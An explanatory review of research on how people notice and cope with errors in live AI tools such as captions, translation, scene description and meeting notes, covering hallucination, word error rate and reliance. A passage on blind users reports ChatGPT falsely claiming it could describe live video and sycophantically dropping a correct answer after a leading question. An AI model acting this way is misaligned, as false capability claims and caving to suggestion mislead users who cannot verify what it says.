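# How people experience AI errors in real-time information tools, and what correcting and editing do to their understanding

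## What are real-time information tools, and how do their outputs go wrong?

A real-time information tool is software that interprets speech, sound, images or events for a person while they are still happening. Live captions are the most familiar kind. They show speech as text on a screen, chiefly for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, though plenty of hearing people use them in noisy rooms or when listening to a second language. Live translation tools convert speech into another language. *AutoTerm-SST* (2026) describes one for conference attendees, students on technical courses and clinicians at medical lectures, who choose a language pair, start a microphone and see partial translations straight away. Sound recognition tools send a notification when a doorbell rings or a smoke alarm goes off. Object recognition tools name what is in front of a phone camera, and scene description tools give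 more detail, such as telling a blind user that a door two metres ahead is half open. Term explainers show short definitions of difficult words used in a talk. News-alert tools reduce a developing story to one line on a lock screen. Meeting assistants write notes and lists of who promised to do what, but some do this only after the meeting has ended, so as a group they only partly fit the definition.

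For term explainers at least, there is evidence that the alternatives are poor. In *Personalized Real-time Jargon Support for Online Meetings*, Song, Au and colleagues (2025) asked 16 professionals to keep a diary of unfamiliar terms from their real meetings. Participants logged 123 terms across 47 meetings. They interrupted the speaker to ask in only 4.9% of cases, although they rated this the most helpful response. In 45.5% they waited for an explanation, which they rated least helpful. The meetings were live, but the diaries were self-reported and did not test comprehension. People who rarely ask what a term means are presumably no more likely to ask whether the software's definition is right.

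### From microphone to screen

An output can pass through five stages on its way to the user: capture, transcription or recognition, classification, generation and display. *Exploring the Design Space of Real-time LLM Knowledge Support Systems* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes building StopGap, a prototype that explains terms in videos, and testing it on 24 people. StopGap has all five stages. It captures a video's sound, and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper turns that into text. The language model GPT-4 then picks out the jargon and writes an explanation of each term, and a side panel shows the explanations as flashcards in time with the video. Newer tools may combine several stages in one model, but each stage can still go wrong in its own way.

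Capture fails when a microphone picks up two conversations at once or a camera cuts off half a sign. Later stages cannot recover what the sensor missed; they can only leave a gap or guess. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two speech models rarely hallucinated on recordings of parliamentary speeches, but the rate rose to as much as 20% on noisier telephone calls.

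Transcription tools can mishear, writing a wrong word that sounds like the right one, or hallucinate, producing fluent text that the source or the facts do not support. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, treat hallucination as one result of a wider failure in which the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript. The clearest cases occur during silence, when any text is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) recounts a test in which Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often repeated acknowledgements or subtitle-style phrases. Hallucination is much rarer when the recording contains speech. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and that roughly 38% of those cases involved potentially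 harmful or misleading statements.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to distinguish hallucinations from mishearings. The annotators listened to recorded company earnings calls and marked every stretch of transcript that had "no phonetic correspondence" with the audio. All seven speech recognisers hallucinated, in 21% to 44% of clips. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. A few stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay" made up much of the invented text. But even for recognisers that mostly inserted trivial words, a language model rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations as severely distorting the meaning.

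At the classification stage, the tool assigns each item to a category. For example, it labels a beep as a smoke alarm or a microwave, a comment as for or against a proposal, and a word as jargon or not. The error at this stage is misclassification, which means the tool puts an item in the wrong category.

A model has the most room to invent things during generation, when it writes the translation, summary or definition. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) lists several forms this can take, including statements that contradict known facts, unsupported statements, true facts combined into a false statement, additions that are not in the given context, and words attributed to the wrong source. The last two matter most for captions and notes, which are meant to be faithful to what a speaker said. For example, if a speaker gets a date wrong and the model corrects it without saying so, the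 notes contain a true date that nobody said. Generation can also produce omissions, where the output leaves out something important from the source.

Even an error-free output can fail when it is displayed. It can appear after the conversation has moved on, disappear before anyone has read it, or show up beside the wrong speaker's name.

### An invented example: "recall"

Suppose an engineer tells a meeting, "After the update the model's recall fell from 91 to 84 per cent, but only on night-time images." In machine learning, recall is the share of the things a model should find that it does find. A term explainer transcribes the sentence correctly but classifies "recall" as a product recall and shows a card that reads, "Recall: the manufacturer has withdrawn this model from sale because of a safety fault."

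Choosing the wrong category for the word is a misclassification. The sentence about the manufacturer is a hallucination, since the engineer mentioned no manufacturer, withdrawal or fault. It is also a fabricated explanation, which is a hallucinated definition, reason or justification attached to an output. The card also contains an omission, because it leaves out that the drop affected only night-time images.

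These errors occur together in this example, but each can occur alone. The tool could correctly classify "recall" as a measure of performance but fabricate an explanation, adding that recall fell because the team had cut its training data. Or it could misclassify the sentence as "product safety" and add no explanation. The difference matters for repair because changing the tag does not correct a false explanation already on the screen. An explanation can also make a wrong tag look better supported than it is.

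In an example from Song and colleagues, a language model might expand the initials "TSU" as Texas Southern University when the company means its Technology Strategy Unit. As with "recall", the letters are correct but the meaning is wrong.

### Real errors in meeting notes

*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of the errors that working systems make on artificial meetings. Language models wrote the meetings of imaginary companies, and synthetic voices spoke them, producing 570 hours of audio. Because the researchers had created the companies, they knew exactly who had said what and what every product was called. They then ran transcription and note-taking systems from OpenAI and Google on 238 of the meetings. The test measured only the systems' outputs and was not run live or with users. The errors below come from the OpenAI system when it was given only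 the audio.

| What the meeting contained | What the system wrote | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| ArcBus, a technical term | "ARC plus" | Transcript |
| PACS.008, a payment-message code | "PAX eight" | Transcript |
| Sonitec SN7142, a component | "Sony Tech SN714" | Summary |
| A task for Darren | A task for "Ryan", a name not present in the meeting | Task list |

The first three are mishearings of a sort, but the summary gives no sign that "Sony Tech" isn't a real supplier. "Ryan" is worse because it has no odd spelling to alert someone reading the task list. When the researchers also gave the system its own notes from earlier meetings, "ARC plus" became "Arctus", which looks like a product name but isn't one. The system wrote "ArcBus" only when it had the company's own vocabulary list.

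### Word error rate

Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate (WER). They line the transcript up against the words actually spoken, count the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The five-word sentence "ArcBus gives us some abstraction" was transcribed as "ARC plus gives us some abstraction". Replacing "ArcBus" with "ARC" and inserting "plus" count as two errors, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40%. If a caption dropped "not" from an invented seven-word sentence, "the trial did not meet its target", the rate would be only 1/7, about 14%, but the caption would state the opposite of what the speaker said. The "recall" sentence has an error rate of 0%, because every word was transcribed correctly and the mistake came later.

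WER counts all words alike, so two versions of a system can score similarly even when one is much better at getting important details right. When the OpenAI system in *OSynth* was given access to the company's documents and voice samples of its staff, its WER fell only from 16.2% to 14.4%, a change within the margin of error. But the share of spoken numbers and dates it got right rose from 68% to 88%, and its accuracy in naming the person responsible for a task rose from 49% to 69%.

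A low WER does not rule out hallucination either. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in clips with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen. WER cannot be calculated for silence, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken (N), which is zero. *AURA* (2026) instead reports the share of speechless recordings for which the recogniser outputs any text. It treats WER on ordinary speech as indirect evidence of hallucination, since WER does not separate hallucinated words from other errors.

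### Which words does this listener not know?

A term explainer also has to select which words to explain. Explaining a word the listener already knows is a false positive, and failing to explain one they don't know is a false negative. Which words need explaining depends on the listener. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*, asked 11 computer scientists how familiar they were with 956 terms from research abstracts outside their field. All 11 agreed on only 19% of the terms, and they split about evenly on 15%.

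*Explain Less, Understand More* (Wu, Wang and Guo, 2025) used the same ratings to compare ways of predicting which terms a given reader does not know. GPT-4 flagged 98.7% of the unfamiliar terms (its recall), but only 47.6% of the terms it flagged were unfamiliar (its precision). A smaller model, trained on each reader's own ratings, scored about 78% on both measures. For every 100 terms that a reader does not know, GPT-4 would flag 99, along with about 109 that the reader does know. The personal model would flag 78, along with about 22 that the reader does know. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Neither study was done live; both used written abstracts and people's own ratings of familiarity.

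False positives seem to be a problem when users have little time. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, seven professionals watched recordings of one another's talks without pausing, to imitate a live meeting. A glossary that was the same for every viewer listed about 23 terms per talk, and viewers found 47% of the entries helpful. A glossary filtered by each viewer's background listed about 10, and viewers found 78% helpful. Average self-rated engagement was 3.93 out of 5 with no glossary, 3.64 with the long one and 4.29 with the short one. One participant called the long version offensive because it "treats me like I know nothing". The sample was small, but the complaint is plausible.

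Training a model on specialist text does not stop it from misidentifying jargon. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) asked two versions of a small language model whether terms in clinical notes were jargon. Where the two disagreed, the medically trained version wrongly flagged jargon 367 times and missed it once, while the general version wrongly flagged it once and missed it 196 times. The general version tended to miss everyday words that also have a clinical sense, as "tears" does when it means ruptures in a muscle. "Recall" is likewise an everyday word with a specialist sense.

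### Comprehension, confidence, trust and reliance

Errors in an output are distinct from their effects on a person's comprehension and confidence. Comprehension means what a person can correctly answer or explain about the content when tested. Confidence is how sure the person is of an answer, and it is calibrated when it matches how often the person is right. For example, 80% of the answers someone gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Studies often blur comprehension and confidence. Song and colleagues labelled one survey score comprehension, but they asked viewers how confident they felt in their understanding. They measured comprehension more closely by having presenters grade the takeaways and questions that viewers wrote. Self-reports can still be informative. When Guo and colleagues had the computer scientists in their study define a sample of terms without looking anything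 up, 81% of the responses matched the participants' earlier self-ratings.

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output or accepting it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction and define over-reliance as accepting incorrect output. They planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and measured how far it influenced the final work of 77 participants. This tested reliance, but the tasks were quizzes, summaries and travel plans, and none involved following a live event.

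Suppose a tool produces 100 outputs, and 20 are wrong. A user accepts 12 of the wrong ones and 76 of the 80 right ones.

Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs = 12/20 = 60%

Under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs = 4/80 = 5%

The user has handled 84 outputs correctly, accepting 76 right ones and rejecting 8 wrong ones. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would handle 80 correctly. An overall success rate can therefore be high even when most of the errors get through. Acceptance is also harder to measure for captions, which have no "accept" button, so researchers have to infer it from what people do next or how they answer questions.

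### What live use changes

Unlike a reader of a written summary, who can go back to the document, someone who doubts a caption has a few seconds to check it while the speaker keeps talking, and often has no independent access to the source. A deaf viewer cannot check a caption by ear, and a listener cannot check a translation from a language they do not speak. StopGap imitates some of this pressure. Liu and colleagues set a minimum of five seconds between cards and did not let users return to an earlier card or moment in the video. They did let users pause the video, although people cannot pause a real meeting. In Song and colleagues' experiment, three of the seven viewers said they sometimes lacked time to read a definition fully, and four wanted to look back at definitions later. The researchers then added a glossary that stays on screen.

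Speed also affects the quality of the output. When Song and colleagues used their explainer in one live meeting of ten people, they replaced its language model with a weaker one that could keep up. Most participants rated the tool well, but two rated it poorly because it picked the wrong terms. The researchers attributed this partly to the weaker model and partly to errors in the meeting platform's captions. The survey measured usability, workload and perceived benefit, but did not test comprehension.

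Many live captioning and translation tools also revise their output, displaying words before the sentence is over and replacing some of them as more sound arrives. This can disturb reading. In the invented example, the words that settle the meaning of "recall" ("from 91 to 84 per cent") come after it. An explainer that waits for them is more likely to choose the right sense, but its card arrives late. One that answers at once may have to withdraw its card about product recalls a few seconds later, when some listeners will already have read it and looked away.

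## How do people discover that a live output is wrong, and how do they react?

To discover that a live output is wrong, people have to compare it with something else. People in the studies below compared outputs with what they saw or heard themselves, what they already knew, an earlier output, another tool or another person. For example, someone at the engineer's meeting who reads the card about a product recall may have heard the speaker mention percentages, which makes a withdrawal from sale unlikely, or she may already know what recall means in machine learning.

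The people who most need a tool usually lack the quickest way to check its output. A blind user cannot look at the scene, but can often touch the object, listen, or probe with a cane. A deaf user cannot check captions by ear, but can compare them with the speaker's lips and face, the slides, other people's reactions and the preceding captions. A newcomer to a subject can see and hear everything, but lacks the background knowledge that would help them recognize a wrong definition. All three can turn to another tool or person, but a second captioning app working from the same poor sound may make the same mistake, and the professionals who kept diaries for Song and colleagues rarely interrupted a speaker to ask.

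An absurd label is easier to catch than a fluent invention. If an app marks a drinks bottle as a pole, anyone who can see the bottle knows the app is wrong. A fluent invention tends to be plausible, and a person without access to the source has little besides general expectations to check it against. One example is the task assigned to a non-existent "Ryan" in *OSynth*.

Omissions may give users no cue that anything is wrong. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), 10 blind and low-vision people asked questions about a 3D computer model and then copied it in clay. A researcher reading from a script played the part of the AI, so this was not a test of a working tool. Participants found the descriptions good enough for a general impression but not for specifying a change to the model, because that depended on features they had not known to ask about. Their understanding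 of the object could be incomplete even if every answer they received was true.

### Checking with partial sight

NavSight is a phone app for people with low vision, who have some usable sight. It recognises 21 kinds of outdoor object in the live camera view, such as kerbs, cars and crossings, and outlines or colours the ones the user has selected. In *NavSight in the Wild* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 12 people aged 25 to 88 used the app on their own walks for about a week, filled in daily surveys and were then interviewed. The app logged how long they used it and which settings they chose but, to protect their privacy, not the camera feed or what it recognised. The study therefore relies on participants' reports of the errors they noticed and has no record of the ones they missed.

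All 12 participants noticed errors by comparing the shapes on the screen with what they could see for themselves. One man also used background knowledge, reasoning that a pavement should be a straight or curved strip, so irregular scattered pieces had to be wrong. Five people reported false positives, such as a handrail marked as a fence. Three reported false negatives that depended on the object's angle. The app recognised traffic cones only when they were upright, and it lost a bicycle that had fallen over.

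To notice a false negative, a person has to see the object without the app's help, so people probably notice fewer of them. When the researchers tested the recognition model on street photographs, it missed 79% of crossings and 70% of sewer drains, against 17% of cars. Yet every participant's median rating of the app's accuracy was at least 3 out of 5, or "somewhat accurate". The two results are not directly comparable because the photographs did not come from the participants' walks, but participants could only take account of the errors they knew about when they rated the app.

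Participants cared more about what an error hid than about how many errors the app made. Five said that false positives were sometimes useful, because the highlighted object might be a hazard anyway. One woman took the app into a shopping mall, where it marked the aisles as pavement, which helped her steer between the shelves. Two others reported that it sometimes coloured a step as part of the pavement, which hid the change in height. This error is much more dangerous than labelling a handrail as a fence, and a person with poor sight is also less likely to notice it.

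The oldest participant, a man of 88, gave the app a median rating of 5 for accuracy and 2 for helpfulness. He thought it unsafe to use while walking, so he stopped at junctions and obstacles, opened it to check what he saw and closed it again. The log recorded him opening it 28 times in one 36-minute session. He complained that it outlined obstacles only after he had seen them. Because he could see the objects himself, he could check the app but had little use for it. One woman, by contrast, relied on the app to tell kerb from pavement when both were wet, even though she was one of three people who reported that it recognised paths less well in the rain.

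### Theories about the cause

Five participants formed theories about why NavSight made mistakes, and some acted on them. One thought walking made the highlights flicker, so she held the phone upright. Two believed the app was more accurate when it had fewer kinds of object to find, so they deselected some. Another attributed an improvement to switching from solid colours to outlines. Wu and colleagues could not test these theories because they had no recordings of what the app had recognised. A wrong theory can be harmful, since someone who deselects poles to improve accuracy will get no warning of poles.

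People also mistook the effects of their own settings for errors. Two participants had set the background to go completely dark, so the screen was black whenever the app found nothing to highlight, and both thought the app had broken. One left it that way for three days before she realised why, and the other needed help from the researchers.

Two participants could not explain the app's errors. One saw it mark a drinks bottle on the ground as a pole but ignore a bench nearby. The other saw it mark some stair handrails as fences but not others. Both said the inconsistency reduced their trust, and one said it "lessens the faith you have" in something meant to protect you. This seems reasonable, because users could learn to discount the fence labels if the app always marked handrails as fences, but they have no rule to apply when it does so only sometimes. Still, the evidence is what two people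 said in interviews, and the study did not measure whether they relied on the app less afterwards.

### Testing a description without seeing the scene

People with no usable sight often test a description by acting on it. For *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) accompanied eight people, six blind and two with low vision, through tasks such as sorting spray bottles and finding an umbrella in a room. Participants used a ChatGPT feature, released in December 2024, that answers spoken questions about live video from a phone. The researchers logged and filmed the sessions so they could compare ChatGPT's answers with the scene. They recorded what participants did and said about trust, but did not test comprehension.

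One man asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice bottle. It agreed, but stayed silent as he turned the bottle all the way round. He concluded that it probably could not read the label. Another man suspected that ChatGPT was not watching continuously. It assured him that it could describe what it saw as he moved the camera, but when he panned around the room, he heard nothing. He told the researchers, "It's lying to me." Six of the eight participants asked ChatGPT directly whether it could give live descriptions and received false assurances, so moving the camera was a better test than asking.

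Some of the details it made up were easy to catch, as when it told one woman that the umbrella was "inside your bed" in a room with no bed. Others were plausible. It told another woman, who was facing a wooden door, that the lift should be behind it. Her follow-up question exposed this as a guess, because it replied that it had assumed so from typical building layouts.

The same woman had a worse result with two spray bottles, both scented with ruby grapefruit. ChatGPT identified the scent correctly. When she asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer, then said that the label read peppermint citrus. She asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, and it apologised for its original, correct answer. She noticed that ChatGPT tends "to say yes to what you say", a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This makes comparison with an earlier output unreliable,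 because the later answer may depend on what the user suggested in between.

When ChatGPT could not read a label, it asked one blind woman whether she could read it herself. Participants did better when they combined its descriptions with other cues. A woman with some sight in one eye found a building's entrance by listening for people coming in and walking towards the light ChatGPT had mentioned. A blind man said he supplemented the descriptions with sounds because depending on the descriptions to get around could be very dangerous.

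ChatGPT's cheerful tone made errors harder to suspect. It told people "You're almost there!" when it had misdirected them. One man said the human-like voice gave "a false sense of security" when the tool was "dead wrong on certain things". He would rather have no information than misleading information.

### Checking more when more is at stake

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI, an app that describes a photograph and answers questions about it. Of these, 55 took place in a laboratory and 363 came from ten-day diaries. The app works from still photographs, so this was not live use. Participants were in a hurry in only a small minority of the diary interactions, and they had far more time to check than someone following a conversation.

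People often recognised errors because an answer contradicted what they knew or failed when they tried to use it. The app gave one woman an expiry date of February 2024 for a bag of salad, and she knew it could not be that old. The same check would not have caught a date that was wrong by a few days. A few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. They had no easy way to check these answers and trusted the app by default.

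In interviews, participants said they checked more when a mistake would matter more. They trusted the app to identify food and clothes, but two said they would ask a sighted person about medication. For medicine labels and medical reports, people wanted a sighted person's confirmation or answers from several AI tools. Checking also depended on how difficult it was. When the app described where something was, they could check by touch. They checked text less often, and generally trusted it if it matched what they expected. One participant believed the app would not invent information when it read a package.

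Repeating the question was another common check. One woman said she would ask about colours a couple of times, especially black, grey and navy, to see whether she got the same answer. A changed answer is a good reason for doubt, but the tool may misread the same dark photograph the same way twice, so getting the same answer again is weaker evidence that it is right. Asking a leading question is riskier. When the app priced a dog bed at $699.90, a man asked whether the label actually said $69.99, and the app then gave him the correct price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that the app may simply have agreed with him. To the user, this exchange looks just like the one about peppermint citrus, which ended with the wrong answer.

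People's feedback to the app did not always reflect whether it had helped them. In the laboratory, one woman told it that a description was "helpful" although she had not managed to find the door from its answers alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to be positive about the technology. Participants judged most of their diary interactions successful, but these could include interactions with errors that nobody noticed.

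Other evidence suggests that people don't reliably check more when the stakes are high. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people using a visual description app. As their trust grew, users began to use the app for high-stakes tasks such as inspecting medical records, even though its output was sometimes wrong. The two findings could both be true, because people may be cautious about medicine in principle, or when they first use a tool, and become less cautious after weeks of answers that seemed right. Researchers could settle this by recording what the same people check over several months, since interviews only show what people say they would do.

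Besides seeing better than an AI agent, a sighted helper may point out a problem that a blind person has not thought to ask about. With an agent that speaks only in reply, the user has to suspect the problem first. Rudaz and colleagues filmed one blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket, first with a voice agent and then with a sighted volunteer over the phone. Only the volunteer could begin a new action in response to what the camera showed. The comparison rests on two recordings of one person, but it is consistent with the silences that Chang and colleagues recorded.

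### Students and children

Newcomers to a subject can see the whole output but may not know enough to judge it. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had encountered, how they identified them and what they thought caused them. The students wrote about coursework and other ordinary use of language models, not live tools. The study relied on the students' own accounts, which could include only the hallucinations they had noticed.

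Slightly over half of the 96 usable comments about detection described judging the answer from its own content. Students grew suspicious when an answer was illogical, unexpected, too general or too long, or when it lacked sources. One mentioned "using big words to make it seem intelligent". The other comments described checking the answer, and 70% of those involved an outside source, such as lecture slides, or running the code. In the rest, students asked the same model the question again, asked it for a source or asked how confident it was. Checking with the same model is weak because a model that has invented an answer can also invent a source for it. Two students said that they could not identify hallucinations at all.

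Although they were studying computing, the students were often wrong about what caused the errors. Many thought the model searches a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. A student who believes this may expect made-up answers only on obscure topics and be less careful with familiar ones. Others blamed a bug in the algorithm or a badly written prompt.

For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) deliberately inserted errors into chatbot replies. In their workshops, 115 learners aged about 7 to 18 built 119 chatbots by writing a purpose, a personality and rules, and by setting sliders such as how confident the chatbot should sound. A hidden program graded each chatbot's settings for clarity, coherence and how specific its constraints were. If any grade was low, a model rewrote the chatbot's reply to be factually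 wrong but still fluent and in character. The learners could not turn this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it. The rewriting stopped once none of the grades were low.

This would be a good way to measure how many errors children notice, because the researchers knew which replies the program had altered, but they did not report that figure. They reported how the children explained trustworthiness and changed their designs. Rules and guidelines accounted for 31% of changes in the logs, more than any other part of the settings. One middle-school student said the chatbot had been "hallucinating a lot", so the student added a rule telling it always to double-check information. The student said the rule helped a lot, and had seen the words "double check the information" in the reasoning the tool displayed.

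That success may have had a different cause. Adding almost any clear rule could have raised the grade for the settings and stopped the hidden rewriting, even if the chatbot checked nothing. If so, the student noticed real errors, made a sensible change and saw an improvement, but misunderstood why it worked. The participants in the NavSight study who adjusted their phones and settings could have been misled in the same way.

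Some children did not count wrong answers against a chatbot. Middle-school students built 34 hobby chatbots, instructing five to give incorrect answers and another five to give nonsense or go off topic. One student called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to be wrong, because both did what they were meant to do. So a child who calls a chatbot trustworthy in a survey may not believe its answers. Older students more often linked trust to a chatbot admitting its limits, but the age groups attended different workshops, so age may not explain the difference.

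### Frustration and blame

Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described hallucinations as "very frustrating" and, in one case, "disappointing and quite creepy". The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Rapp and colleagues, in which novices often took nonsensical answers from language models as signs of independent behaviour and could find them unsettling. Someone who understands the software better would be more likely to see a simple mistake.

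App reviews offer a larger but less controlled sample. Massenon and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, analysed reviews of mobile apps that use AI and found that those reporting hallucinations were significantly more negative. According to Shoufan and Esmaeil's summary, the analysis covered three million reviews, and hallucinations made up 1.75% of the reports of AI errors. Of these hallucination reports, 38% concerned factual mistakes, 25% nonsense and 15% fabricated information. These figures don't measure how often the apps hallucinate, because a reviewer has to notice the error and be annoyed enough to write about it. Nonsense is therefore probably more likely to be reported than plausible inventions.

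Many people blame themselves first. Wu and colleagues note earlier research in which blind and low-vision people blamed themselves when camera-based AI failed, and several of their own participants looked for the cause in how they held or configured the phone. A blind woman in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study said she asked herself whether the app had told her correctly and whether she had done something wrong. Bad camera angles do cause errors, but a user who assumes the fault is hers may keep taking photographs when the model cannot answer.

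People who see errors in AI news summaries blame news providers as well as AI developers, even when the assistant caused the mistake, according to BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*. The BBC and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults in May 2025 about AI assistants that answer questions about the news. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The survey measured attitudes and did not observe people reading the news. The BBC also has an interest in the findings because its own reputation is at risk.

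Many people are already exposed to such errors. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) cites a Reuters Institute finding that 7% of people who follow news online get it from AI assistants, as do 15% of those under 25. These readers can at least open the original article, if the assistant links to it and they think to check.

People have less reason to check a summary on a lock screen. In December 2024, Apple's notification summaries, which condense several alerts into a line or two, showed some iPhone users a false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. The claim appeared beside the BBC's icon, with only a small symbol to mark it as a summary, so readers could easily mistake it for the BBC's own. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It restored them as an option in iOS 26, released that September, with a warning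 that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

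## How do errors affect comprehension while information is still arriving?

When a live caption contains a wrong word, the reader has to work out what the speaker probably said while more words appear. If this takes too long, she misses part of the next sentence, even if the tool transcribed it perfectly, and may have less context for repairing the next error. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024), in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, note that caption readers do not know what the speaker meant to say, so they have to repair mistakes from context, whoever made them. Deaf viewers also have to divide their attention between the captions and the picture. One viewer in the study gave up on the captions of a fast clip and watched the action instead, "because I couldn't go back and forth".

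In *Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022) measured how much people understand under this kind of pressure. Fourteen Czech speakers, ten of whom knew almost no German, played German recordings once, without pausing, while automatic Czech subtitles appeared with the timing of a live system. They then answered factual questions that a teacher had written from the German original, about one for every 30 seconds of recording. Unlike most of the studies below, this one tested comprehension, but it simulated the live conditions.

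On average, participants answered 33% of the questions correctly. People who could consult the finished translation while answering got 59% right, and for 81% of the questions at least one of two such readers was right. So the translation contained most of the answers, but live viewers missed or forgot many of them. The gap between 33% and 59% overstates how much reading live reduced comprehension, because people with the text in front of them didn't have to remember it. The translation system is also several years old, and a better one would presumably leave fewer errors to correct.

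### Equal error rates, unequal damage

Suppose a nurse says, "Do not take the tablets before the scan." Here are two invented captions of that sentence:

- Do not take tablets before the scan.
- Do take the tablets before the scan.

Each caption is missing one of eight words, so each has a word error rate of 12.5%. The first is missing an article, which doesn't change its meaning. The second is missing "not", so it gives the patient the opposite instruction. Because the second is still a normal English sentence, nothing prompts the reader to correct it.

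In *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) give an example with more errors. Two transcripts of the same 20-word sentence each contain five errors, for a rate of 25%. One drops small words such as "on", "we" and "of". The other turns "lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains". Kafle and Huenerfauth designed a metric, Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE), to separate such cases. It scores the impact of each error as

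impact = α × U + (1 − α) × D

where U is how hard the correct word is to predict from its context, D is how far the wrong word's meaning is from the correct one, and α sets the balance between them. Anyone can fill the gap in "The ___ was barking at the mailman", but nobody can guess the missing day in "The meeting is scheduled on ___". ACE gives the transcript with the missing small words a score of 0.28 and the one with the relief worker 0.65, where higher is worse.

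Predictability may matter especially to deaf readers. Kafle and Huenerfauth cite eye-tracking research in which deaf readers looked directly at only about 30% of the words in a text and tended to skip the predictable ones. Some researchers think many deaf adults work out a sentence's meaning from its main content words. If so, errors in those words would do the most harm. When 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people compared pairs of transcripts with identical word error rates, they preferred the ones with better ACE scores. They were rating usability, and the study did not test their comprehension.

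### Errors and delay on live television

Arroyo Chavez and colleagues tested whether such metrics predict what viewers think of real television captions. In their main experiment, 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and 17 hearing people each watched 24 short clips, some with the broadcaster's live captions and some with professionally made ones. The researchers removed the delay from the live captions so that viewers would judge only the text. Word error rate correlated fairly weakly with ratings of caption quality (−0.36 or −0.44, depending on how the captions appeared on screen). ACE2, a later version of ACE, correlated more strongly (−0.63 and −0.53). The study's comprehension scores are viewers' own ratings of how much they understood.

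Viewers may also be poor at judging accuracy when they cannot hear the speech. In a pilot, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched silent clips. Four of the clips had professional captions that were about 99% accurate, but for two of those clips, half of the viewers said they had noticed errors. In the main experiment, which kept the sound, hearing viewers complained about errors in the live captions significantly more than deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers did, presumably because they could compare the text with the speech.

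*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study by many of the same researchers, with the delay restored. They recruited 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Each participant watched 16 clips from a pool of 70 recorded from live US television, and 86 returned for a second set. After each clip they rated the captions' quality and their own understanding from 1 to 7, which produced 4,832 pairs of ratings. Some captions were the broadcaster's, most of them probably made by people, and the others came from a commercial speech recogniser.

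| Captions | Average delay | Quality | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, synchronised | none | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcast, as transmitted | about 8.5 seconds | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic, synchronised | none | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic, delayed | 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |

When captions had no delay, viewers rated broadcast and automatic captions almost equally, although the broadcast captions had twice the average word error rate (33.8% against 17.2%). One likely reason is that human captioners paraphrase, and word error rate counts a harmless paraphrase as several errors. Viewers may also have overlooked some errors, because missing passages were among the most common faults in the broadcast captions and a viewer who cannot hear the speech may not know that anything is missing. Word error rate also predicted quality ratings much less well for automatic captions, the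 kind most real-time tools produce, than for broadcast captions (−0.39 against −0.69).

Delay lowered the ratings of broadcast captions by 1.4 points for quality and 0.9 for understanding. Like a wrong word, a delay can make viewers miss what follows. One viewer described seeing people on screen react to something the captions had not reached yet, trying to find out what had happened, and then having to "forget everything else that they talked about". Another found captions with mistakes easier to follow than late ones, "unless a large chunk was missing entirely". Hard-of-hearing viewers marked the delayed broadcast captions down by about two points, more than deaf viewers did. Many of them combine sound with text, and a delay means the two no longer match. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech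 Recognition*, similarly found that deaf and hard-of-hearing people preferred word-for-word captions with a short delay to edited ones with a longer delay.

Thompson and colleagues' participants could replay a clip as often as they liked and answered no questions about its content. Their ratings show that delay is unpleasant and makes people feel they understand less, but a viewer at home who cannot replay the programme could lose more understanding than these ratings indicate.

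### Hearing viewers and second-language listeners

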